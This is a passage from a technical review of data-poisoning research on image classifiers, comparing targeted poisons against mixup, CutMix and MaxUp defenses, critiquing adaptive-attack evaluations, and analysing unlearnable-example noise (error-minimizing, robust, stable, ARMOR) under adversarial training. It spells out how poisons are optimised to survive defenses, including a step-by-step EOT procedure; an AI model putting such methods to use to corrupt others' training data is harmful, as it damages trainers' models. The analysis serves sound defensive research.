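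An attacker can compute gradients through all three augmentations, whereas JPEG compression blocks them. Mixup multiplies the gradient for the stored pixels by $\lambda$, and CutMix sets it to zero wherever the other image covers the poison. For MaxUp, the attacker computes the loss on all four copies and backpropagates through the copy with the highest loss. This makes the attack straightforward to program, although it may still fail to find a good perturbation.

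The table compares augmentation with gradient noise on unequal terms. Against gradient noise, Borgnia and colleagues included the noise in the attack's optimization, using a straight-through estimate (BPDA with the identity as the substitute). For the augmentations, they describe only a change to the surrogate. This difference may be one reason the adaptive attack did so well against noise, so the table may overstate the advantage of augmentation.

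### Why CutMix cannot be at 60%

The 60% success rate against CutMix is for one particular adaptive attack. A poisoner who knows about CutMix can still release the non-adaptive poisons, which succeed 75% of the time, so the worst case for the trainer is at least 75% if both rates are exact.

The defense may be considerably weaker than either attack alone shows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running several attacks and counting the best result for each image. In 20 runs, rates of 75% and 60% correspond to 15 and 12 successes. If both attacks faced the same 20 targets, at least one succeeded on 15 to 20 of them, depending on the overlap, which gives a combined rate of 75% to 100%.

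A poisoner could not fully achieve this combined rate. Someone who attacks a finished classifier can try both versions and keep the one that works, but a poisoner has to release the data before the trainer's model exists. The poisoner can still train several models with CutMix on each set of poisons and choose the set that succeeds more often, though this choice will sometimes be wrong because training is random.

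Borgnia and colleagues attribute this result to the rectangle's unpredictable position. That could explain why adapting would bring the poisoner little benefit, but not why it would make the attack weaker, because a non-adaptive poisoner doesn't know the position either.

If the drop, a difference of three runs, is more than chance, the surrogate may explain it. A model trained with CutMix learns to recognize objects from fragments, but the attack computes its poisons on whole images. The perturbations might work on whole images with that surrogate but poorly on the cut images that the trainer uses. Optimizing the poisons through the CutMix step would test this.

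### Does mixing dilute the poison?

The extended paper by Borgnia and colleagues proposes that mixing dilutes the poisons with clean images. In four-way mixup with equal weights, each image contributes a quarter of the blend, so a perturbation of 16/255 shrinks to 4/255. But each blend uses four images, so each poison appears four times in an average pass through the data.

| Images in each blend | Appearances of a poison per pass | Size of the perturbation each time | Poison appearances in total |
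|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16/255 | 500 |
| 2 | 2 | 8/255 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 4/255 | 2,000 |

For a small perturbation, the change in the training gradient is roughly proportional to the perturbation. If $J$ is the matrix that converts a change in the pixels into a change in the gradient, a poison in a $k$-way blend changes the gradient by about $J\Delta_i/k$. Over $k$ appearances, this adds up to

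$$k \cdot J\,\frac{\Delta_i}{k} = J\Delta_i$$

To first order, mixing gives the model weaker, more frequent doses of the poison, but the total dose is the same as without mixing.

The calculation assumes that $J$ is the same for a blend as for the original image, which is only roughly true. The other images in the blend change how the network responds, so the poison's gradient may no longer point in the right direction.

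Mixing also dilutes the label. In a four-way blend, the poison's label has a weight of one quarter, so the part of the gradient that connects the perturbation with this label shrinks to 4 × ¼ × ¼ = ¼ of its original size. The other three quarters of the label weight belong to randomly chosen images, usually from other classes. A poison that depends heavily on its label will lose more than the simple calculation suggests. Effects that grow with the square of the perturbation also shrink to a quarter.

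The experiment may not have used equal weights. The 2020 paper describes drawing them at random from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 1$, while the extended paper describes equal weights, but both give the same success rates for four-way mixup. Random weights still average one quarter, so the first-order total would stay the same. But a poison would make up more than half of the blend in one appearance out of eight, or about once every two passes.

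The table of success rates is stronger evidence than this calculation. The trainer mixes the images in the same way whether or not the poisoner has adapted, so the dilution is identical in both tests. Yet adapting the surrogate raised success against four-way mixup from 5% to 55%, a difference that dilution can't explain. Much of the protection in the non-adaptive test must have come from a mismatch between the surrogate and the trainer's model.

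Geiping and colleagues observe that their own poisoning defense similarly causes a poisoner with an ordinary surrogate to compute the wrong perturbations, because the trainer uses a different procedure. They add that most changes to training, including new augmentations and different learning rates, would have this effect. The protection disappears once the poisoner copies the change.

The adaptive attack succeeded 55% of the time against four-way mixup, compared with 90% without a defense. Dilution may explain part of the gap. The smoother decision boundary that mixup encourages and the poisoner's failure to optimize through the blending could also contribute.

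The same calculation applies to CutMix. Each image appears twice per pass on average, once as the background and once as the source of the pasted piece. Together, these show as many pixels as one whole image, all with the perturbation at full strength. The adaptive attack had its highest success rate against cutout, although the differences are small enough to be chance. If only the amount of poison mattered, cutout should have protected better than mixup or CutMix, because it removes pixels without showing them elsewhere.

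Dilution with clean images also depends on the poisoner altering only a small share of the data. If 1% of the data is poisoned and a poisoned image is blended with three others, all three are clean about 97% of the time. When a poisoner has altered the whole data set to make it unlearnable, there are no clean images to mix in. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) found that mixup was generally the most effective of the tested augmentations at disabling such poisons. But none of cutout, CutMix and mixup raised accuracy on clean test images for a ResNet-18 trained on the stronger version of the paper's own noise.

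### Cuts and worst cases

Cuts may be harder to prepare for than crops, even when the amount of poison is the same. The standard CIFAR-10 crop keeps at least 77% of the image. The CutMix rectangle covers half of the image on average, before clipping at the image's edges, and it can cover almost all of it. If distant parts of a perturbation work only in combination, a cut that separates them can destroy the effect.

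The position of any single rectangle probably matters little, because the effects of favorable and unfavorable cuts largely average out over 500 poisons. It is unclear whether a perturbation of 16/255 can produce an average gradient that points in the right direction when the model trains on only pieces of it. A pattern in which every piece contributes on its own would be a good candidate, and optimizing through CutMix would favor such patterns.

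In these experiments, Borgnia and colleagues kept CutMix's random activation, which applies the augmentation only some of the time. The model therefore also trained on poisons that CutMix had not altered, which may be one reason the non-adaptive attack still succeeded in 75% of runs.

MaxUp makes the augmentation depend on the model. A poisoner can draw random cutouts from the same distribution as the trainer, but which of an image's four versions MaxUp selects depends on the current parameters of the trainer's model. These change throughout training, and the poisoner has only the parameters of a finished surrogate, for which MaxUp may select a different version. The poisoner can still simulate the selection, but less accurately than a crop, which doesn't depend on the model.

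The perturbation also affects which augmented version of an image MaxUp selects. If the perturbation makes the image easier to classify, MaxUp will tend to select versions in which cutout has hidden it, whereas a perturbation that raises the loss will tend to remain visible in the selected versions. A poisoner who optimized through the selection could try to exploit this, so the worst-case rule does not necessarily favor the trainer.

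The adaptive attack succeeded in 81.25% of runs against ordinary cutout but only 20% against MaxUp with cutout. Both defenses use the same kind of transformation, so the difference must come from MaxUp choosing the version with the highest loss. The success rate was lower even though MaxUp was off for the first five of the 40 training passes.

It is less certain how the selection protects the model. It may make the model smoother, as the theorem by Gong and colleagues suggests, or the model may learn less from all its training images, including the poisons. The three defenses with the lowest adaptive success rates, MaxUp, strong gradient noise and four-way mixup, also had the lowest accuracy on clean images. Comparing them with an ordinary model of similar accuracy, such as one whose training was stopped early, would help separate the two explanations.

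### Standards for adaptive evaluation

Borgnia and colleagues did test an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues set a higher standard for attacks on trained classifiers. They advise attacking the whole defense, including every component if possible, and especially any input processing. For mixup or CutMix, this would mean passing the gradient through the mixing step. They also write that an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores the defense, and they suspect that an attack that doesn't is unsuitable. The adaptive attack on CutMix didn't do substantially better, so by this standard it may be unsuitable.

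*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists a similar warning sign. If an attack without access to the model does better than one with full access, the full-access attack is probably not making effective use of that access. The defense may appear strong only because the attack's optimization went wrong.

One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke also relied on mixing. *Mixup Inference* (2019) proposes blending each test image with other images and averaging the classifier's outputs. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, the test image made up 60% of each of 15 blends. *Mixup Inference* had reported 63.4% accuracy against an attack that ignored the mixing and about 57% against its own adaptive attack, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defense.

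The appendix to *Mixup Inference* describes an adaptive attack that averages gradients over several blends. Tramèr and colleagues examined the code and found that it instead averaged finished adversarial examples, each from an attack that worked poorly. They passed the gradient through the complete mixing procedure, drew new images at each of 50 steps, and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, which showed that nearly all of the apparent protection had come from the weakness of the original attack.

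Random partner images therefore did not stop an attacker who included them in the optimization. The same approach may not work for poisons, because the attacker in that test had the finished model and could optimize each test image directly. But the result is a good reason not to treat a poisoning test that leaves out the mixing step as the worst case.

### Later tests

Some later papers on poisoning defenses offer an argument in place of an experiment with an adaptive poisoner. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) proposes a defense that adds an optimized perturbation and fresh random noise to the training images. It argues that a poisoner would have to consider too many noise patterns, because an image with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible patterns even if the noise takes only two values per pixel.

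The number of random patterns a defense can apply is a poor measure of how hard it is to break. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the designers of the random resizing and padding defense dismissed an attack over many patterns as "computationally impossible", yet EOT broke the defense using only a sample of patterns at each step. If the noise averages to zero, its first-order effects also cancel over many draws. The defense in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* may work for other reasons, but the size of the search space does not show that it will withstand an adaptive poisoner.

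*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes more cautious claims about its own defense, EPIC. To get around EPIC, a poisoner would need effective poisons whose gradients form clusters. The paper argues that optimizing for this throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the poisons. It leaves one possible attack, choosing more carefully which images to alter, for future work.

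Geiping and colleagues carried out a more thorough adaptive test, though for a different defense, which simulates poisoning during training. Each training step treats part of the batch as hypothetical targets, runs five steps of gradient matching on the other images, and then trains the model on the whole batch with the correct labels. Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, this defense reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 0% over 20 independent runs, though the Wilson interval still extends to 16%. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took about 16 times as long.

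The adaptive attack first trained the surrogate with the same defense and settings. Including the defense in the optimization of the poisons made the attack weaker, because the extra perturbations masked the gradient, so the optimization could no longer follow it to a good solution.

The same paper reports the opposite result for adversarial training with a small radius. A poisoner could overcome this defense by adding adversarial noise to the poisons during the optimization, as long as the trainer's radius was smaller than the poisoner's perturbation bound. Optimizing through the trainer's crops and flips also made the attack much stronger.

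The evidence from other defenses therefore does not show whether optimizing through mixup, CutMix or MaxUp would strengthen gradient matching. When Geiping and colleagues tested CutMix and MaxUp again, they changed only the surrogate. The extended paper by Borgnia and colleagues derives a privacy guarantee for mixup with noise. It mentions an "improved adaptive attack" in its experiments on that combination but does not explain the improvement. It also reports that MaxUp with added noise of scale 16/255 completely stopped adaptive gradient matching. Against MaxUp without noise, the measured success rate is still 20% for a poisoner who adapted the surrogate. A poisoner who also optimized through the selection of the hardest version could compare both sets of poisons before releasing the more effective one.

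## Error-minimizing noise made robust

If every image in a data set carries error-minimizing noise, the trainer has no clean images to mix in but can use adversarial training, which defeats the ordinary form of this noise. A poisoner can design the noise to withstand adversarial training, but it must then also withstand crops and flips.

### Why low loss leaves little to learn

Huang and colleagues compute error-minimizing noise by alternately training a surrogate model and adjusting the noise. In each round, they train the surrogate on ten batches of altered images, then adjust the noise on every image in 20 small steps that lower the surrogate's loss. They stop once the surrogate mislabels fewer than 1% of the altered images. The surrogate's training rounds have to be short, presumably because its loss would be low even without noise if it had already learned the images.

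The trainer's model starts from random parameters, so its loss on the altered images is high at first. Huang and colleagues want the model to lower that loss by learning to connect the noise with the label. For this to work, the noise has to be easier to learn than the picture. Once the model has learned the noise, the loss is close to zero and the training gradient is small, so the picture has little further influence on the parameters. Test images carry no noise, so the model does badly on them. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 19.9% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for one trained on clean images.

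The noise protects the altered images but doesn't stop the trainer from learning from unaltered ones. A model trained with noise on 80% of the images reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for one trained on the clean 20% alone. In a face recognition test, 50 of the 10,575 people had noise on their photographs. The model recognized 16% of new, clean pictures of them and 86% of those of everyone else.

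All of these CIFAR-10 models trained with random shifts, crops, flips and rotations. When Huang and colleagues tested stronger augmentations, accuracy stayed at 19.3% with cutout and 22.4% with CutMix, but rose to 58.5% with mixup. This is almost the reverse of the non-adaptive tests on targeted poisons, where CutMix protected the trainer least. CutMix leaves the noise in each piece of an image at full strength, while mixup weakens the noise and overlays it with noise made for another image.

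Noise that is the same for every image in a class withstood mixup much better, holding accuracy to 17.6%. But a trainer can detect the repeated pattern more easily, and most later experiments give each image its own noise.

Adversarial training was the most effective countermeasure. With a radius of 8/255, equal to the bound on the noise, it gave about 85% accuracy. Fu and colleagues later measured 84.8% accuracy for adversarial training at this radius on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the noise apparently had no effect. When Huang and colleagues tripled the noise bound to 24/255, accuracy fell only to 79%.

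### Error-maximizing poisons

Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues did the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). They train a model $f_0$ on clean data, freeze it, and turn each training image into an adversarial example for it. The image keeps its correct label $y$. In the class-targeted version, the perturbation solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_0(x + \delta),\, g(y)\big)$$

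where $g$ assigns a fixed wrong class to each correct one. (Fu and colleagues print a maximum here, which would push the image away from the wrong class and is probably a misprint.) If $g$ pairs dogs with frogs, every picture of a dog carries faint features that $f_0$ associates with frogs. A new model can learn that these features mean "dog" and then mislabel real frogs.

The fixed pairing seems essential. Huang and colleagues found that noise that only raises the loss on each image does not stop a model from learning. *ARMOR* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with accuracy of 84.7% for untargeted poisons and 20.7% for class-targeted ones. Mixup raised the class-targeted figure to 32.8%, about the same as for error-minimizing noise in the paper's tests.

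These poisons can also withstand crops and flips. Fu and colleagues rebuilt the class-targeted attack and optimized it through random augmentation. Accuracy was 22.5% under ordinary training with crops and flips, but adversarial training at a radius of only 1/255 raised it to 92.2%, compared with 93.7% on clean data. This recovery is plausible because adversarial training teaches a model to ignore features that a small perturbation can change, and error-maximizing poisons consist of such features.

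### Adding the trainer's perturbation

Adversarial training replaces the trainer's usual objective with

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|a_i\| \le r} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + a_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the perturbation that the trainer adds to image $i$ and $r$ is the training radius. When the image carries error-minimizing noise, the trainer looks nearby for a version on which the loss is high again. Fu and colleagues recorded the loss during training and found that with a larger radius, the curve for altered data came to coincide with the curve for clean data.

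The poisoner therefore needs a low loss at every point that the trainer's perturbation can reach. Robust error-minimizing noise adds the trainer's search to the poisoner's objective:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{\|a_i\| \le \hat r} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f'(x_i + \delta_i + a_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For a given noise $\delta_i$, the formula's inner maximization finds the trainer's response that raises the loss most. The poisoner chooses the noise that keeps the loss low even after that response, and the surrogate $f'$, with parameters $\theta$, trains on the resulting data. The poisoner doesn't know the true radius $r$, so the formula uses a guess, $\hat r$.

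### The radius condition

The method can work only if the noise is allowed to be larger than the trainer's perturbation. Suppose the poisoner raises a pixel from 120 to 128. A trainer with a perturbation radius of 4 can move it to any value from 124 to 132, so some of the noise always remains. With a radius of 8, the trainer can return it to 120.

The same argument applies to the whole image. If $\hat r \ge \varepsilon$, the trainer's options include $a = -\delta$, which removes the noise exactly. The worst case is at least as bad as any single option, so

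$$\max_{\|a\| \le \hat r} \mathcal{L}\big(f'(x + \delta + a),\, y\big) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}\big(f'(x),\, y\big)$$

No noise within the bound can then reduce the surrogate's adversarial loss below its loss on the original image. Fu and colleagues conclude that $\varepsilon$ must exceed $\hat r$, and their experiments suggest setting $\hat r$ to half of $\varepsilon$.

Tao, Feng and colleagues had already looked at this from the trainer's side in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021). They showed that the adversarial risk on altered data is an upper bound on the natural risk, or ordinary loss, on the original data. When $r \ge \varepsilon$, averaging the inequality over the training set gives

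$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \max_{\|a_i\| \le r} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \delta_i + a_i, \theta),\, y_i\big) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

A trainer who makes the left side small has also learned the original images without seeing them. This holds for any noise within the bound, including noise designed for adversarial training.

In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove the inequality again and conclude that such training will recover the original test accuracy. That conclusion is too strong, because the inequality concerns the loss on the training images, not on new ones, and it helps only if the trainer can make the adversarial loss small. In practice, the trainer also finds the worst perturbation only approximately.

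Adversarial training also reduces accuracy. In experiments by Fu and colleagues on clean data, a radius of 8/255 lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 84.8% on CIFAR-10, from 76.3% to 58.3% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and from 80.7% to 53.1% on the first 100 classes of ImageNet. A trainer who wants the guarantee against noise of 8/255 has to accept losses of this size. A guarantee against noise of 16/255 would require twice the radius, and Huang and colleagues report that adversarial training then has trouble converging even on CIFAR-10. A poisoner can therefore make the guarantee very hard to obtain by using larger noise, which is more visible.

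The 2021 result covers accuracy on unperturbed test images. Many people use adversarial training to obtain a model that resists adversarial examples, and this requires more. If the model must withstand test perturbations of size $s$, the trainer has to undo the noise and then still search a distance $s$ around the original image. The choice $a = b - \delta$ does both and has length at most $\varepsilon + s$, so for $r \ge \varepsilon + s$,

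$$\max_{\|a\| \le r} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x + \delta + a, \theta),\, y\big) \;\ge\; \max_{\|b\| \le s} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x + b, \theta),\, y\big)$$

Trainers usually set the radius equal to $s$. Tao and colleagues exploit this choice with their stability attack in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated by Non-Robust Features?* (2022). The poisoner slightly alters the training data to strengthen features that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, so that adversarial training no longer produces a robust model. Tao and colleagues prove that, in a simple statistical model, adversarial training on the poisoned data at the conventional radius fails to give robustness, and they analyze why the trainer needs a larger radius.

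### Averaging over crops and flips

The first version of robust error-minimizing noise had another weakness. When the trainer combined adversarial training with ordinary crops and flips, the noise stopped working. Fu and colleagues therefore added expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_A \; \max_{\|a_i\| \le \hat r} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f'(A(x_i + \delta_i) + a_i),\, y_i\big)$$

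The order matches the trainer's. The random crop or flip $A$ acts on the stored image with its noise, and the trainer perturbs the result. Each random version of an image therefore has its own worst perturbation. For CIFAR-10, the program trains the surrogate as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 images and give each some initial noise.
2. Draw five random transformations. For each one, transform the noisy images and search for the worst perturbation in ten steps.
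3. Average the five resulting gradients with respect to the noise, move the noise a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip it to the bound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise has taken ten steps.
5. Draw one more transformation, search for the worst perturbation again, and update the surrogate on the resulting images.
6. Return to step 1 with a new batch, for a total of 5,000 batches.

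The poisoner then freezes the surrogate and computes the final noise for each image in the same way. Each batch requires 10 × 5 × 11 gradient computations for the noise and 11 more for the surrogate, or 561 in total. Creating the noise for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for ordinary error-minimizing noise.

Fu and colleagues compared noise made with and without EOT on two data sets and at three training radii. The noise bound was 8/255, and every model was a ResNet-18 trained with crops and flips. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, which is low when the noise works.

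| Data set | Training radius $r$ | Clean data | $\hat r$ = 2/255, without EOT | $\hat r$ = 2/255, with EOT | $\hat r$ = 4/255, without EOT | $\hat r$ = 4/255, with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 94.7% | 29.2% | 20.6% | 18.6% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.4% | 91.7% | 25.4% | 91.8% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 89.5% | 89.2% | 75.1% | 89.4% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 76.3% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
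| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 68.9% | 68.9% | 7.0% | 70.0% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 64.5% | 63.5% | 61.9% | 63.8% | 27.1% |

When the noise was generated without EOT, accuracy under adversarial training was within about one point of that from training on clean data in every case. The same noise worked well against ordinary training, so crops and flips alone did not defeat it. Fu and colleagues do not report adversarial training without crops and flips, so it is unclear whether the noise would have worked against that.

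Without EOT, the poisoner no longer averages the noise's gradient over transformations, and the surrogate no longer trains on transformed images. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

The same experiments also suggest that augmentation can help even a poisoner who ignores adversarial training. With $\hat r = 0$, the objective reduces to that of ordinary error-minimizing noise, with EOT added. At a training radius of 1/255, this noise held accuracy to 9.5% on CIFAR-100 and 12.8% on the ImageNet subset, compared with 71.5% and 74.9% for ordinary noise. On CIFAR-10, however, it did slightly worse than ordinary noise, at 27.2% compared with 22.1%. EOT is the main difference between the two methods, as far as the paper describes them.

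### Results by training radius

Fu and colleagues compared their robust noise with ordinary error-minimizing noise and the class-targeted error-maximizing poisons. The bound was again 8/255, every training image contained noise, and they generated the robust noise using expectation over transformation (EOT).

| Data set | Training radius $r$ | Clean data | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing | Robust, $\hat r$ = 2/255 | Robust, $\hat r$ = 4/255 |
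|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 20.60% | 27.09% |
| | 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 22.60% | 28.21% |
| | 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 25.41% | 30.69% |
| | 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 46.18% | 35.80% |
| | 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 75.14% | 48.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 76.27% | 1.60% | 13.75% | 3.03% | 10.14% |
| | 1/255 | 71.90% | 71.47% | 70.03% | 5.68% | 11.99% |
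| | 2/255 | 68.91% | 68.49% | 66.91% | 7.03% | 14.15% |
| | 3/255 | 66.45% | 65.66% | 64.30% | 27.29% | 17.74% |
| | 4/255 | 64.50% | 63.43% | 62.39% | 61.88% | 27.10% |
| ImageNet subset | 0 | 80.66% | 1.26% | 9.10% | 6.20% | 13.74% |
| | 1/255 | 76.20% | 74.88% | 75.14% | 13.42% | 21.58% |
| | 2/255 | 72.52% | 71.74% | 70.56% | 27.06% | 29.40% |
| | 3/255 | 69.68% | 66.90% | 67.64% | 41.18% | 35.76% |
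| | 4/255 | 66.62% | 63.40% | 63.56% | 51.78% | 41.66% |

At a training radius of 4/255, only the noise prepared for that radius lowered accuracy substantially on all three data sets. Noise prepared for 2/255 had almost no effect on CIFAR-100 at that training radius. Preparing for stronger adversarial training than the trainer uses also weakens the poison, but by less. Under ordinary training, raising $\hat r$ from 2/255 to 4/255 increased the trained model's accuracy by about seven points on each data set.

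A radius of 4/255, half the noise bound, already weakens the noise. On CIFAR-10, the poisoner's best result rose to 48% accuracy, far above the 10% of random guessing. Doubling both the noise bound and the radius helped the poisoner. With noise of 16/255, prepared for and tested at a radius of 8/255, accuracy was 36.4% on CIFAR-10, 23.3% on CIFAR-100 and 26.6% on the ImageNet subset.

Protection also matters when only some of the images carry noise, as when a trainer collects photographs from many people. Fu and colleagues altered 60% of CIFAR-10 with noise prepared for 4/255. At a training radius of 2/255, the mixed data gave 88.5% accuracy and the clean 40% alone gave 88.7%, so the altered images did not improve accuracy. At a radius of 4/255, the mixed data gave 89.6% and the clean 40% alone gave 85.1%. The trainer recovered useful information from the altered images, even though the same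 kind of noise still reduced accuracy by 41 points when it covered the whole data set.

The poisoner prepared for adversarial training that limits the change to each pixel, but a trainer can also limit the perturbation's total length, the square root of the summed squares. The noise still lowered accuracy under this kind of training, but much less at the larger of the two lengths tested. For noise of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 32.9% at a length of 50/255 and 62.8% at 100/255, compared with about 93% and 90% on clean data.

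### Random perturbations in the noise step

The surrogate and noise updates both use worst-case perturbations. Liu and colleagues removed these perturbations from each type of update in turn, using CIFAR-10 and a training radius of 4/255. Training on clean data at that radius gives 89.5% accuracy.

| Perturbation in the surrogate's updates | Perturbation in the noise's updates | Accuracy | Time to create the noise |
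|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Worst case | 46.72% | 22 hours |
| None | Worst case | 88.28% | 15 hours |
| Worst case | None | 37.90% | 6 hours |
| Worst case | Random | 30.26% | 6 hours |

The poisoner needs an adversarially trained surrogate, because the noise barely worked without one. But simulating the trainer's search for adversarial perturbations while adjusting the noise made the noise less effective and took most of the computing time. Liu and colleagues replaced that search with random perturbations of the same maximum size and call the result stable error-minimizing noise. They kept the averaging over random crops and flips.

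This result bears on the open question of how to adapt targeted poisons to mixup and CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues changed only the surrogate, which looks like an incomplete adaptation. For error-minimizing noise, however, adapting the surrogate provided most of the benefit, and simulating the defense more faithfully in the other step made the results worse. The perturbations serve a different purpose here, so the result may not carry over to targeted poisons, but it is a reason not to assume that simulating more of the defense always makes an attack stronger.

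Liu and colleagues suspect that the worst-case perturbations are too much alike. During optimization, the noise and the perturbations adjust to each other on one surrogate model, but after release the noise is fixed and the trainer's model produces different perturbations. In a two-dimensional map, random perturbations overlapped more with those from actual training than the worst-case ones did. The explanation is plausible, but the map discards most of the information about the perturbations, and the search for worst-case perturbations could also be making the noise's gradient harder to follow. Geiping and colleagues reported that problem when they optimized poisons through their own defense.

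Stable noise reduced accuracy more than robust noise did in most tests. When the poisoner guessed the training radius correctly, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.5% at a radius of 2/255 and 31.9% at 4/255, compared with 25.4% and 48.2% for robust noise. The comparison on the ImageNet subset is less even than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used robust noise prepared for 4/255 at every training radius. At 2/255, accuracy was 13.8% with stable noise and 29.4% with that robust noise, but robust noise prepared for 2/255 had reached 27.1%.

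The improvement also depends on the trainer's architecture. On CIFAR-100 with a VGG-16, stable noise had no effect (57.1% accuracy, the same as with clean data), whereas robust noise reduced accuracy to 48.9%. Neither kind protected the data from a DenseNet-121.

Liu and colleagues also varied the poisoner's guess, averaging three runs per setting. For a trainer who used 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

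| Radius the poisoner prepared for | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a training radius of 4/255 | 89.30% | 67.52% | 35.63% | 62.09% | 31.92% |

Preparing for a radius of 1/255 lost more than half of the protection, although they describe the effect of a wrong guess as slight. The poor result at 3/255 doesn't fit the pattern, and the spread between runs is too small to explain it. Overestimating the radius was much safer. Noise prepared for 4/255 limited accuracy to 10.5% under ordinary training and 21.7% at a radius of 2/255. A poisoner who doesn't know the trainer's radius should therefore prepare for a large one.

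More random draws per step also helped. When Liu and colleagues increased the number from one to six, accuracy fell by nearly eight points. Each draw contains both a new crop or flip and a new random perturbation, so either could have caused the drop.

A small test on face photographs shows that error-minimizing noise can lower accuracy under adversarial training without being made robust. With 1,020 training images of ten people, adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 gave 50.6% accuracy on clean data, 19.7% with ordinary error-minimizing noise, 11.5% with robust noise and 11.1% with stable noise. Ordinary noise had failed completely on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. The test set had only 180 images, too few to distinguish robust noise from stable noise.

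### Choosing an augmentation for each class

Robust and stable noise prepare for crops and flips by averaging over them. ARMOR, the method of Gong and colleagues, prepares for a wider range of augmentations by choosing one at a time. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f'(\mathcal{A}(x + \delta,\, p_y)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ applies the operation $p_y$ currently chosen for class $y$. The program selects from 18 options, including rotation, color changes, cutout and no change at all. For each class, it takes two batches of altered images, applies a candidate operation to one of them, and compares the training gradients of the two. It chooses the operation with the highest cosine similarity,

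$$p_y = \arg\max_{o} \; \cos\big(\nabla x_1,\, \nabla \mathcal{A}(x_2, o)\big)$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the average gradient of a batch. The program updates the noise with the chosen operations and then selects again, so a class may meet several operations over the whole run.

Gong and colleagues reason that a good augmentation preserves the distribution of the images, so a competent trainer will prefer one that changes the gradient little. Their selection rule favors the operations that change the gradient least, but these are probably the easiest for the noise to survive. A poisoner preparing for the worst case would instead select the operation that changes the gradient most. The published experiments do not test the selection rule separately.

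The method also adds a module to the surrogate model that combines information from all parts of the image, because augmentation is supposed to make a model depend less on local details. When optimizing the noise, it takes smaller steps if the gradient is large.

In the main tests, the trainer used DeepAA, which learns a combination of operations from the same list. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a noise bound of 8/255.

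| Noise | No augmentation | Mixup | DeepAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.09% | 95.03% | 94.49% |
| Error-minimizing | 25.08% | 33.65% | 56.05% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 24.15% | 31.58% | 43.25% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 20.74% | 32.78% | 40.20% |
| ARMOR | 12.85% | 21.15% | 28.84% |

ARMOR gave the lowest accuracy in each column. The mixup result is more relevant to a poisoner who doesn't know the augmentation, because mixup was not among the 18 options. Mixup raised accuracy against ARMOR by about eight points over training without augmentation, nearly the same gain as against ordinary error-minimizing noise. ARMOR's advantage under mixup therefore comes mostly from being stronger without augmentation.

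Some of that strength comes from the adjusted step size, which has little to do with augmentation. Against DeepAA, noise with the augmentation step alone gave 42.2% accuracy. The extra module lowered this to 41.9%, and the adjusted step size lowered it to 28.8%. Changing the step size therefore lowered accuracy by 13 points, about as much as the 14 points the augmentation step gained over ordinary error-minimizing noise. Gong and colleagues did not give the older methods the same step-size rule, so the comparison overstates how much anticipating the augmentation helps.

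Gong and colleagues also present the weakness of unlearnable examples to augmentation as new, although Huang and colleagues had reported in 2021 that mixup raised accuracy to 58.5%. Gong and colleagues measured only 33.7% with the same noise and augmentation. This difference is larger than most gaps between methods in their table, so results from separate papers are hard to compare directly.

The results on faces are less reliable. For ordinary error-minimizing noise under mixup, one table gives an accuracy of 48.0% and another 8.0%. The noise bound is also unclear. The general description gives 8/255 for all methods, but ARMOR's reported accuracy of 23.1% against DeepAA matches the entry for 16/255 in a separate test. At 8/255, that test gives 70.7%, which is weaker protection than the 42.6% reported for ordinary error-minimizing noise.

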